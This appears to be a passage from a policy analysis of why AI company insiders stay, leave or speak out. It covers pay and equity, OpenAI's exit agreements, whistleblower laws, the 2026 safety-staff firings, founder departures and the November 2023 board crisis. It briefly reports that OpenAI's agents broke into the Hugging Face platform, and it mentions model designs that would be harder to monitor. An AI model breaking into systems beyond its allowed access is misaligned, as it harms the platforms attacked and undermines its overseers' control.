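Among these cases, the involvement of an outside body is the factor most closely tied to lasting change. The petition reached nobody outside the chain of command and changed nothing. Wigand and Haugen each score a full point on this factor, and both saw some change that their former employers could not reverse alone. The Maven protest shows that control can bring a faster result, but that result depended on a policy Google was free to rewrite. The six cases provide little evidence about control, because five of them score zero on it.

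Some of these scores are debatable. The General Electric engineers and the SDI physicists both reached Congress, which had the power to act, but each group gets only half a point because it brought mainly expert judgement rather than new evidence. If each got a full point, the SDI pledge would become a case with a strong outside body and no clear effect, and the pattern would look weaker.

Even a perfect pattern would prove little with so few cases. Suppose that three of the six had succeeded, and that a condition with no effect at all happened to be present in three of them. There are 20 ways to pick three cases from six, so the condition would match the successes exactly one time in 20. With four such conditions, independent of one another, the chance that at least one would match is

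1 − (19/20)⁴ ≈ 19%

These six cases are also famous. A fairer sample would include people whose complaints a regulator had the power to act on but ignored, and it would make an outside body look less decisive than it does here.

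## What AI company insiders lose by leaving or speaking out

A rival may withdraw its job offer if a researcher criticises her old company when she leaves. Insiders at an AI company therefore stand to lose very different amounts by leaving and by speaking out, so the stay-or-leave inequality has to be calculated separately for each.

For AI staff, the reward of staying (R in that inequality, p × R < O − C) is mainly future salary, unvested equity, access to computing power and influence over research. Vested equity normally doesn't count towards R, because an employee keeps it whether or not she defects. It matters only if the company can take it back or stop her from selling it.

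### Pay, equity and rival offers

Competition for staff in 2025 drove packages for a few of the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi. Kahn and Goldman say established companies use cash pay in the high six and seven figures to attract top talent. Equity can be worth more than the cash. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, though a few very large grants can raise such an average well above what most employees receive.

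Employees of a private company can't freely sell their shares, so the company arranges occasional sales. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic ran a smaller buyback that year, which let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their equity, capped at $2 million each. These figures are more than a year old, and both companies have grown a great deal since.

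Equity usually vests in instalments over several years, which gives people a reason to stay. Competition has weakened this incentive. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among researchers' perks, and Google and Meta have offered equity that recipients could turn into cash within months. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped making new employees wait six months for their first shares. Faster vesting means employees have less to lose by leaving. California also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. Google DeepMind's London staff are less free to move to a competitor, because British courts will enforce such agreements for limited periods.

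Researchers told Axios that they also care about computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A rival can offer all of these too.

Being rich does not necessarily make people feel free to speak. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly wealthy technology workers, told Axios that clients with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their luck changed. Some researchers expect their skills to lose value as AI systems do more of the work of building AI. Someone who expects only a few more years of very high earnings will be reluctant to give up two of them.

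### What public criticism costs

Suppose a researcher expects $5 million in pay and vesting shares over the next two years and has a 90% chance of staying long enough to collect it, so staying is worth $4.5 million. A rival offers her $5 million over the same period, and changing jobs costs her $0.2 million. Leaving quietly is worth $4.8 million, so she leaves.

Now suppose she publicly accuses her old company of recklessness as she leaves. Assume this gives the rival an even chance of withdrawing its offer, in which case she takes a non-profit job that pays $0.6 million over two years. Her outside option falls to

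0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = $2.8 million

After paying $0.3 million for legal advice, she has $2.3 million, which is $2.5 million less than if she had left quietly instead of speaking out. The table shows what happens if the rival raises its offer.

| Choice | Rival offers $5 million | Rival offers $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Leave quietly | $4.8 million | $5.8 million |
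| Leave and criticise | $2.3 million | $2.8 million |

The extra million makes a quiet exit worth $1 million more but a public one worth only $0.5 million more. Speaking out now costs her $3 million instead of $2.5 million because she has a better offer to lose. Competition for researchers can therefore increase departures while making public criticism less attractive.

The result depends mostly on the assumed even chance that the rival would turn her away, which is a guess because nobody has measured how often AI companies turn critics away. If the rival didn't care what she said, criticism would cost her only the $0.3 million in legal fees. A company might even welcome someone who had attacked only its competitor. It has more reason to hesitate over someone like Jacob Coxon, who condemned the whole industry.

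On these figures, public criticism is a costly signal and a quiet exit is not.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could make speaking out much more expensive by threatening equity that people had already earned. It asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of those who refused. The agreement also forbade signers to reveal that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because their contract required it.

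Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. The same threat would raise the cost of speaking out for the researcher in the example from $2.5 million to $4.5 million.

Vox revealed the terms on May 17, 2024. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the company had made the same promise, and dropped the clause from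 its standard exit papers.

In June it promised that former employees could take part in share sales on the same terms as current ones. It had previously let current employees sell more. This change mattered almost as much as the first, because former employees can't use their shares to pay a mortgage or a lawyer if they can't sell them.

OpenAI said it had never used its power to cancel equity, but the threat alone can silence people. Nobody knows how many former employees would have criticised the company if they had been free to. Sayidali and colleagues say the company backed down because of media coverage, and that the law offered little protection. OpenAI could therefore bring back similar terms later, much as Google reversed its promise on weapons. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a federal ban, modelled on a Securities and Exchange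 Commission rule, on contracts that discourage protected reports.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes several classes of stock with different voting rights.

Going public weakens a company's hold over its staff in one respect. After an initial restriction of up to about six months, employees can sell vested shares without waiting for the company to arrange a sale. Those who have sold shares can better afford to give up a salary, so departures may cluster around the date the restriction ends, whatever employees think of the company.

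Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, an employee who criticizes it can also lose money through a fall in the share price. If she holds $10 million of stock and her disclosure lowers the price by 5%, she loses $500,000. She cannot legally avoid the loss by selling first, because insider-trading law forbids trading on important information that the public doesn't have.

Employees other than the co-founders will also receive a special class of stock, Class E, once the offering is complete. It pays nothing and carries votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of the directors. A rival can match an employee's pay but can't give her a vote at Anthropic, so the shares give her another reason to stay. They also give staff a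 way to object without going public. But employees with a lot of stock might use their votes to weaken the trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its mission.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities or shareholder fraud. The Act might cover an employee who reported that her company had lied to investors about a model's safety, but probably not one who reported a dangerous model that the company had described honestly.

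### What whistleblower law covers

Most private-sector whistleblower law in the United States protects people who report that an employer broke the law. But AI researchers often worry about conduct that is dangerous yet legal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who warned the government before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that person.

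Three measures deal with AI companies in particular:

| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Still a bill in August 2026 | Whistleblower rules apply from August 2, 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and some others |
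| Dangerous but legal conduct | Only if the risk is catastrophic | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific" and the company failed to respond appropriately | No, but the act makes some poor risk management illegal |
| Who may receive a report | Certain people inside the company, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Certain people inside the company, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | The employer or authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |

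California (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must be likely enough to contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. A chatbot that slightly worsened thousands of users' mental illnesses would not meet this definition, however great the total harm.

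The definition of a covered employee in California's AI law leaves out many people who might discover a problem. An engineer who found alarming test results while fixing a server would probably have to rely on more general laws for protection. Late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

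SB 53 is more generous to the employees it does cover. Large companies must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) counts the secure channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights among the law's strengths. In court, an employee only has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

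That rule addresses the common difficulty of proving retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised. As Sayidali and colleagues note, almost nobody can prove retaliation in a case like this, so the outcome may depend on which side has the burden of proof.

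The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports of dangers well below California's threshold, which LawAI considers the bill's most important feature. Gitau and colleagues object to the condition that the company must have failed to respond appropriately. Because the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, a company could point to a cosmetic measure and argue that the employee had no protection. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* adds that the bill should cover reports that a company broke its own safety rules.

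The remedies may also be too small for the best-paid staff. The bill would provide double back pay, but courts have not settled whether that includes unvested equity. A researcher who earns $500,000 in salary and $2 million in equity a year, and wins her case after a year without work, would have lost $2.5 million. She would get $1 million if only salary counted, or $5 million if equity was included. Gitau and colleagues also want protection for employees whose visas depend on their jobs, and for staff of the outside organisations that test models.

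In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered an amendment that would add nearly the same text to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The EU's AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Neglecting such a risk can therefore be illegal in itself, so fewer reports of dangerous conduct go unprotected. Unlike either American measure, the directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But European protection is of limited use to an employee in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

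The three measures offer little help to someone who gives a general public warning. A researcher who tells a newspaper that the whole industry is moving too fast may not be describing a specific danger or a breach of any rule, and the American measures don't cover disclosures to newspapers. She has to rely on her savings and on finding another employer.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) says they were accused of sharing confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required.

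In a fuller statement on October 9, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

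The three had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies the day before. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny being the source of a press leak about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also say they believe that their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. Each gives a different account of what led to the dismissal:

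- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing the relevant policies at the time and that he tried to follow them.
- Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
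- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI has not connected the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. The public evidence does not settle whose account is right.

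The letter says the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang said more bluntly that the message to staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". The three want to persuade OpenAI to change course, so their word alone is weak evidence of how colleagues feel. But the dismissals could have a chilling effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for every one, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may avoid things the company still permits.

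Suppose the researcher in the earlier example has a 90% chance of collecting her $5 million, and working closely with an outside evaluator would lower it to 80%. Doing so would cost her $500,000 in expected pay, before counting pay from any new job. Clearer rules, as requested in the letter, would reduce this cost. Staff who believe OpenAI's explanation and know its policies well may see no added risk.

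Whistleblower law might not help in a case like this. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists independent evaluators among those who may receive a protected report. Korbak and colleagues also describe their contacts with outsiders as ordinary work, which would mean they had not defected when OpenAI fired them. They broke openly with the company in their letter. Under the exit terms OpenAI used before May 2024, publishing such a letter could have put a former employee's vested equity at risk.

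### Belief as a reason to stay

Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI's mission "has been central to our lives". People who feel that way may stay even when a rival would pay them more. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern about recruits who join for the money rather than the mission.

Belief can be added to the inequality as a further reward, B, for the good that a person thinks she does by staying. She then leaves when

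p × R + B < O − C

If the researcher in the example valued that good at $1 million, staying would be worth $5.5 million to her, and she would turn down the rival's first offer. Models of regime elites usually leave out the value of such a good.

For many AI staff, B depends on what they expect to happen without them. A careful researcher who resigns may be replaced by a less careful one, and a careful company that slows down may let a less careful rival build the most powerful systems first. On either view, leaving makes the world more dangerous, even if the work itself is dangerous. Anthropic's filing gives some support to the second view. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will not slow down on its own, and it says it will lose to rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research.

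The argument that a person's departure would make the company less safe without slowing it down assumes that someone else can do her technical work but nobody else can have the same influence on the company's decisions. Both can be true of a respected safety lead whose job is to advise on releases. They are less likely to be true of an engineer who makes models more capable and has no say in how the company uses them. Her staying does little good if she is easy to replace, and if she is hard to replace, leaving would slow the work she fears.

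A second reply is that if staff at every company keep working because they fear a worse rival, they can all be right and still face more danger than if every company slowed down. Suppose two companies are racing and the chance of a catastrophe is 20%. If only one slows down, the chance rises to 25% because its careful staff lose their influence over the leading systems. If both slow down, it falls to 5%. Staff who want to minimise the danger should therefore keep working if they expect the other company to race, but should want to slow down if they expect it to slow down too. Rules that bind every company would remove the advantage of racing.

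The belief is also convenient, since it lets people keep very large salaries with a clear conscience. That is a reason to check it against events, though it may still be true. Erica Newland, who stayed at the Justice Department to limit the harm, later decided she should have withheld her work. An AI researcher could guard against the same mistake by writing down what she expects to achieve by staying and which company decisions would show she was wrong.

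Employees who stay because they believe their company is more careful than its competitors may leave with little warning if they stop believing it. Their pay and outside offers could be the same as before, and a raise would do little to keep them.

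## Founders, directors and investors who broke with AI companies

Founders, directors and investors can break with a company in ways that ordinary employees cannot. A founder can raise money for a rival, a board can dismiss the chief executive, and investors can, in principle, withhold funding. Founder departures from AI companies are now almost routine. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within five days.

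The technology industry has an older precedent for a founders' exit. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor, hired young scientists and engineers in California to make silicon devices. He managed them badly and shifted the laboratory's work away from the transistors they wanted to build. In 1957 several of them asked Arnold Beckman, whose company financed the laboratory, to put someone else in charge. Beckman wavered, then backed Shockley. That September eight of them left together and founded Fairchild Semiconductor with about $1.4 million from an East Coast camera and instrument company.

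Fairchild's founders had raised their complaints before they left Shockley's laboratory, and their departure did great damage because they knew how to make the devices. The laboratory never made a profit, and Beckman sold it in 1960. Fairchild became the leading company in the field and then lost its own founders. Two of them, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, started Intel in 1968.

### Founders who started rival AI companies

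Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2017 the founders discussed adding a for-profit company that could raise far more money. According to GeekWire's history, which is based on more than 200 court documents, OpenAI says that Musk agreed this was necessary and that the talks ended when the other founders refused him full control. Musk testified that he knew about the early discussions but that Altman had assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Musk left the board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

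Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its charitable mission. By the trial in spring 2026, he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit $150 billion, and he wanted Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, removed. A nine-person jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict on May 18, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, as Fortune (2026) reports, so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

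OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk did stand to gain commercially, but Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who had no stake in xAI, had raised the same objection as Musk in March 2018. Scott wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans, because he could not imagine they had meant to fund a closed, for-profit company.

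The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI around the end of 2020. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy. They said they wanted a company that put more weight on safety. There had also been a struggle over who would run OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and then its chief scientist, later wrote that Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, Sutskever faults Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those conditions, but admits that he did not know exactly what they were. If his account is right, the Anthropic group resembled Shockley's engineers, who also sought a change of management before they left.

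Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within months. He testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left that September and later raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab. Neither attacked OpenAI when leaving. Murati later said in testimony for Musk's lawsuit that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). The lawsuit failed to change OpenAI, but it put on record objections that two of its most senior people had not made public when they left.

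All eleven of Musk's co-founders at xAI had reportedly left by the end of March 2026. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) notes that SpaceX had acquired xAI the month before, at a value of $250 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in 2024, Igor Babuschkin started a venture capital firm in 2025, and another co-founder promised in February 2026 to remain "a friend of the team". These people made no public demands, so most of the exits do not count as defections. Together, though, the exits may be the most complete loss of founders at any large AI company. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports that Musk said in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it.

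xAI also went to court over its losses. It accused OpenAI of inducing a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to take trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Even a failed lawsuit can make rivals more careful about whom they hire, though Li was an employee and xAI's co-founders seem to have had little trouble leaving.

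### Who left first, and what their exits changed

Research on ruling parties predicts that insiders with their own following, money or contacts will defect first. Musk, by far the richest of OpenAI's founders, left in 2018. The group that founded Anthropic left next and soon had wealthy backers. Sutskever and Murati could raise billions almost entirely on their reputations.

This is weaker support than it looks. Nobody can found a frontier AI company without backers, so a list of people who did will contain only people with good outside options, whatever made them leave. A fair test would include equally well-connected people who stayed. Brockman had money and a reputation in 2020 and again in 2024, and he is still at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, was much less prominent than Murati but left months before her. xAI doesn't provide a test either, because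 everyone on its founding team could easily find work elsewhere and everyone left.

The case of the Shockley engineers suggests a small correction to the prediction. When the eight decided to leave, they had no backers and at first looked for an employer that would hire them all. Arthur Rock, a young banker, persuaded them that they could start their own company. An insider's outside option therefore depends partly on whether financiers are looking for people like them. Few financiers were doing so in 1957, but many have been looking for AI researchers since 2023.

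None of the departures from OpenAI damaged it as badly as the departure of the eight damaged Shockley's laboratory. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two years after the Anthropic group left, and it kept growing after Sutskever and Murati left. Shockley's laboratory was tiny and lost the core of its technical staff in one day, whereas OpenAI lost excellent people a few at a time and could afford to hire more.

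The argument that founders who leave a company restrain it rests mostly on Anthropic's example. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the training and release of stronger models to safety measures. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But governments were asking for such policies ahead of an international AI safety summit in Britain, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic influenced the other two companies. All three companies wrote their own policies and can change them.

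Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, and Anthropic's models are now among the strongest in the world. If the danger comes partly from a race between companies, the founders who left over safety concerns have also added competitors to it. Anthropic's founders would answer that the race would have happened anyway and that a careful company should be near the front. Whether they are right depends on how much faster OpenAI and Google moved because Anthropic existed, which nobody has measured.

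Exits also give the people who remain more places to go. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and to Thinking Machines six months later. An unhappy researcher can now choose among several companies run by former colleagues, which makes a threat to leave more believable. OpenAI's staff made such a threat in November 2023, though in defence of their chief executive.

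### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the company. In November 2023 the board consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He said in his deposition that this had not been feasible until several directors left, because he needed a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

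The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. It began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever relied heavily on what Murati told him and did not speak to several of the other witnesses he named. He later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

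Among the directors' complaints was that Toner and McCauley had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media. At the 2026 trial, McCauley cited resistance to oversight, lies and the worries of senior staff, and said the directors "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

On Thursday, November 16, the board told Murati that it would dismiss Altman the next day and make her interim chief executive, giving her less than 24 hours to prepare.

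At noon on Friday, November 17, the directors dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Murati had warned Microsoft, the company's largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. The board also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company that night. Jakub Pachocki, then head of research, and a handful of others also resigned that night. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign too. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that the two men were phoning staff and telling them there had been an "evil coup".

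On Saturday, November 18, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman before 8 a.m. By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him.

Around the same time, the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, whose leaders had left OpenAI in 2020, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side proposed it. He recalled that he was "very unhappy" about the idea on a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, and that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

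OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. A nonprofit meant to benefit humanity could reasonably prefer no company to a dangerous one. But the executives also learned from her reply that a director was prepared to see the company disappear.

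On Sunday, November 19, Altman came to the office to negotiate his reinstatement, but the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, which would also hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

On Monday, November 20, OpenAI staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. The first version had 505 signatures, and Tech Monitor reported that Murati and Sutskever were among the signatories. Data Center Dynamics updated its count to 721 during the day, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of about 770 employees had signed by the end of the day. More than nine in ten of the roughly 265 employees who were not on the first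 version signed within hours.

Sutskever apologised publicly that day for his part in the dismissal. Staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides. He testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". At the trial he said he had reversed his position because otherwise "the company would be destroyed" (Observer). He also said he had not been concerned about losing his own equity. This is believable, since he once turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

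Some venture capital investors also looked into suing the board, and Vinod Khosla, an early backer, called on Shear to quit. The three remaining directors were still willing to find out whether employees would leave.

On Tuesday, November 21, the negotiators settled on a new board. Microsoft vetted the candidates by text message, although it had no board seat. When Altman asked about one person, Nadella answered "No". Scott wrote "Strong strong no" about another. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

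The directors did win two concessions: Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation. The investigators concluded in March 2024 that his conduct did not require his removal, and he rejoined the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told the 2026 jury that she had worried because the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

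### Why the board lost

That week, four directors broke with the chief executive, and then nearly the entire staff broke with the directors. The table shows how each defection scores on the four conditions that make success more likely.

| Condition | Directors against Altman | Staff against the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Control | ½: they could take away his post, but Microsoft offered him another within two days | 1: nobody could replace 747 employees quickly |
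| Acting together | ½: four of six voted together, but one changed sides | 1: about 97% signed within a day |
| Outside body | 0: no regulator, court or investor acted on their evidence | 1: Microsoft could employ the staff and supply computing power |
| Strain | 0: the company was growing fast | 1: it had been in crisis since Friday |
| Total | 1 | 4 |

These scores were assigned with the result already known, and the six historical cases showed that the totals can mean very little. The first row explains most of the result. The board controlled the title of chief executive, but that title is worth having only if people accept the authority that goes with it. The board did not control the staff, Microsoft's computers or the investors' money. O'Donnell and Schmitter's soft-liners were at least part of the apparatus that ran the regime, but three of the four directors who dismissed Altman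 did not work at OpenAI.

The board could most easily have met the condition about an outside body. It had a long memo and an executive, Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, but it published none of this. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers about the board's reasons and called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Employees had even less information. In terms of Lohmann's account of protest, the directors acted on private information without sharing it, so their action could not change many minds.

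The directors had reasons for saying little. Details might have exposed the executives who had complained or invited a lawsuit, and telling Microsoft in advance might have alerted Altman. But the secrecy that helped them carry out the dismissal also left them without allies once it was public. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. With months of preparation, the four directors might have secured Murati's public support, briefed Microsoft an hour earlier and had a permanent successor ready.

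Even then they might have lost, because employees had so much money at stake. The investor Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. During the crisis OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that Microsoft would have to pay $25 billion to compensate employees for their equity, or $29 billion if it included Sutskever, according to a report in The Information that Siegler quotes. The lower figure averages roughly $32 million per employee, although individual amounts must have varied enormously. The share sale went ahead after Altman returned.

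Employees also wrote in their letter that the board's conduct had "undermined our mission and company", and many of them admired Altman. Since their financial interest and their stated beliefs favored the same outcome, the letter cannot show which motivated them.

### How loyalty spread

Threshold models of revolt apply equally well to declarations of loyalty. Each employee who publicly backed Altman made him more likely to win, which made it safer for the next person to back him.

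Consider an employee with no strong opinion of Altman. If he returns and she has not signed, she will look disloyal, which costs her 1. If the board wins and she has signed, she will be in trouble with the new management, which costs her 2. She signs if the chance P that Altman returns satisfies

P × 1 > (1 − P) × 2

so she needs a chance above two thirds. Now Microsoft promises her a job, which reduces the cost of signing and losing to 0.5. She will sign once the chance passes one third. The offer would have brought out people like her without altering their view of Altman, and each signature they added would have raised P for everyone else.

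The job offer also made the threat to resign easier to believe, because two of the richest companies in the industry now wanted to hire OpenAI's staff. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, describes how Nadella and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, competed for them that Monday. Nobody ever had to carry out the threat, and some signers might well have stayed if the board had refused to give in.

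The shift was fast even though OpenAI's staff, unlike officers in a coup, did not risk prison for choosing the wrong side. Their wealth depended on the outcome whether or not they took part, because if half of them had left, the shares of those who stayed would have been worth much less. Equity normally gives each employee a separate reason to stay loyal, but here it gave all of them a reason to want the same thing at the same time.

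The letter also looks like a case of preference falsification, at least near the top. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time" (Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)). Both then signed a demand for Altman's return. They may have sincerely believed both that he was dishonest and that losing him would wreck the company. But anyone who read only the signatures would have taken them for supporters. If two of the best-informed people at OpenAI could sign while holding such views, others probably did too, but there is no way to tell how many.

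The failed revolt left Altman stronger, much as a dictator who survives a coup can end up with a more dependent inner circle. The three directors most hostile to him left the board immediately, and by the end of 2024 Sutskever and Murati had left the company. That December, OpenAI announced that it would end its cap on investors' profits.

### What a consequential withdrawal looks like

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but it did more than anyone else outside the company to decide the outcome, in order to protect its investment. This case doesn't show whether investors could use the same kind of power to make an AI company safer. South Africa in 1985 is the best historical example of investors changing what a government could do.

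South Africa had borrowed about $24 billion abroad, and well over half of that was due within a year. Foreign banks had routinely renewed these loans, so borrowers treated short-term money as if it were permanent. In July the government declared a state of emergency in response to an uprising against apartheid. Chase Manhattan, an American bank, then stopped renewing its loans. Other banks quickly followed, because South Africa could not repay everyone at once and a bank that waited might not get its money back.

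The currency collapsed, and at the end of August the government closed the foreign exchange and stock markets. On September 1 it suspended repayment of about $14 billion in debt. Two weeks later a group of South African business leaders flew to Zambia to meet the African National Congress, which the government had banned. They were insiders in a broad sense, and some had decided that the system could no longer protect their businesses.

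Chase's chairman later said the bank had acted to protect its assets and had never intended to bring about change. Apartheid lasted several more years. The government legalised the ANC only in 1990, after continued protest, trade sanctions and the end of the Cold War, so the banks were not the only cause. But their refusal to keep lending hurt because the loans came due on fixed dates, the lenders moved together and no other lender would replace them.

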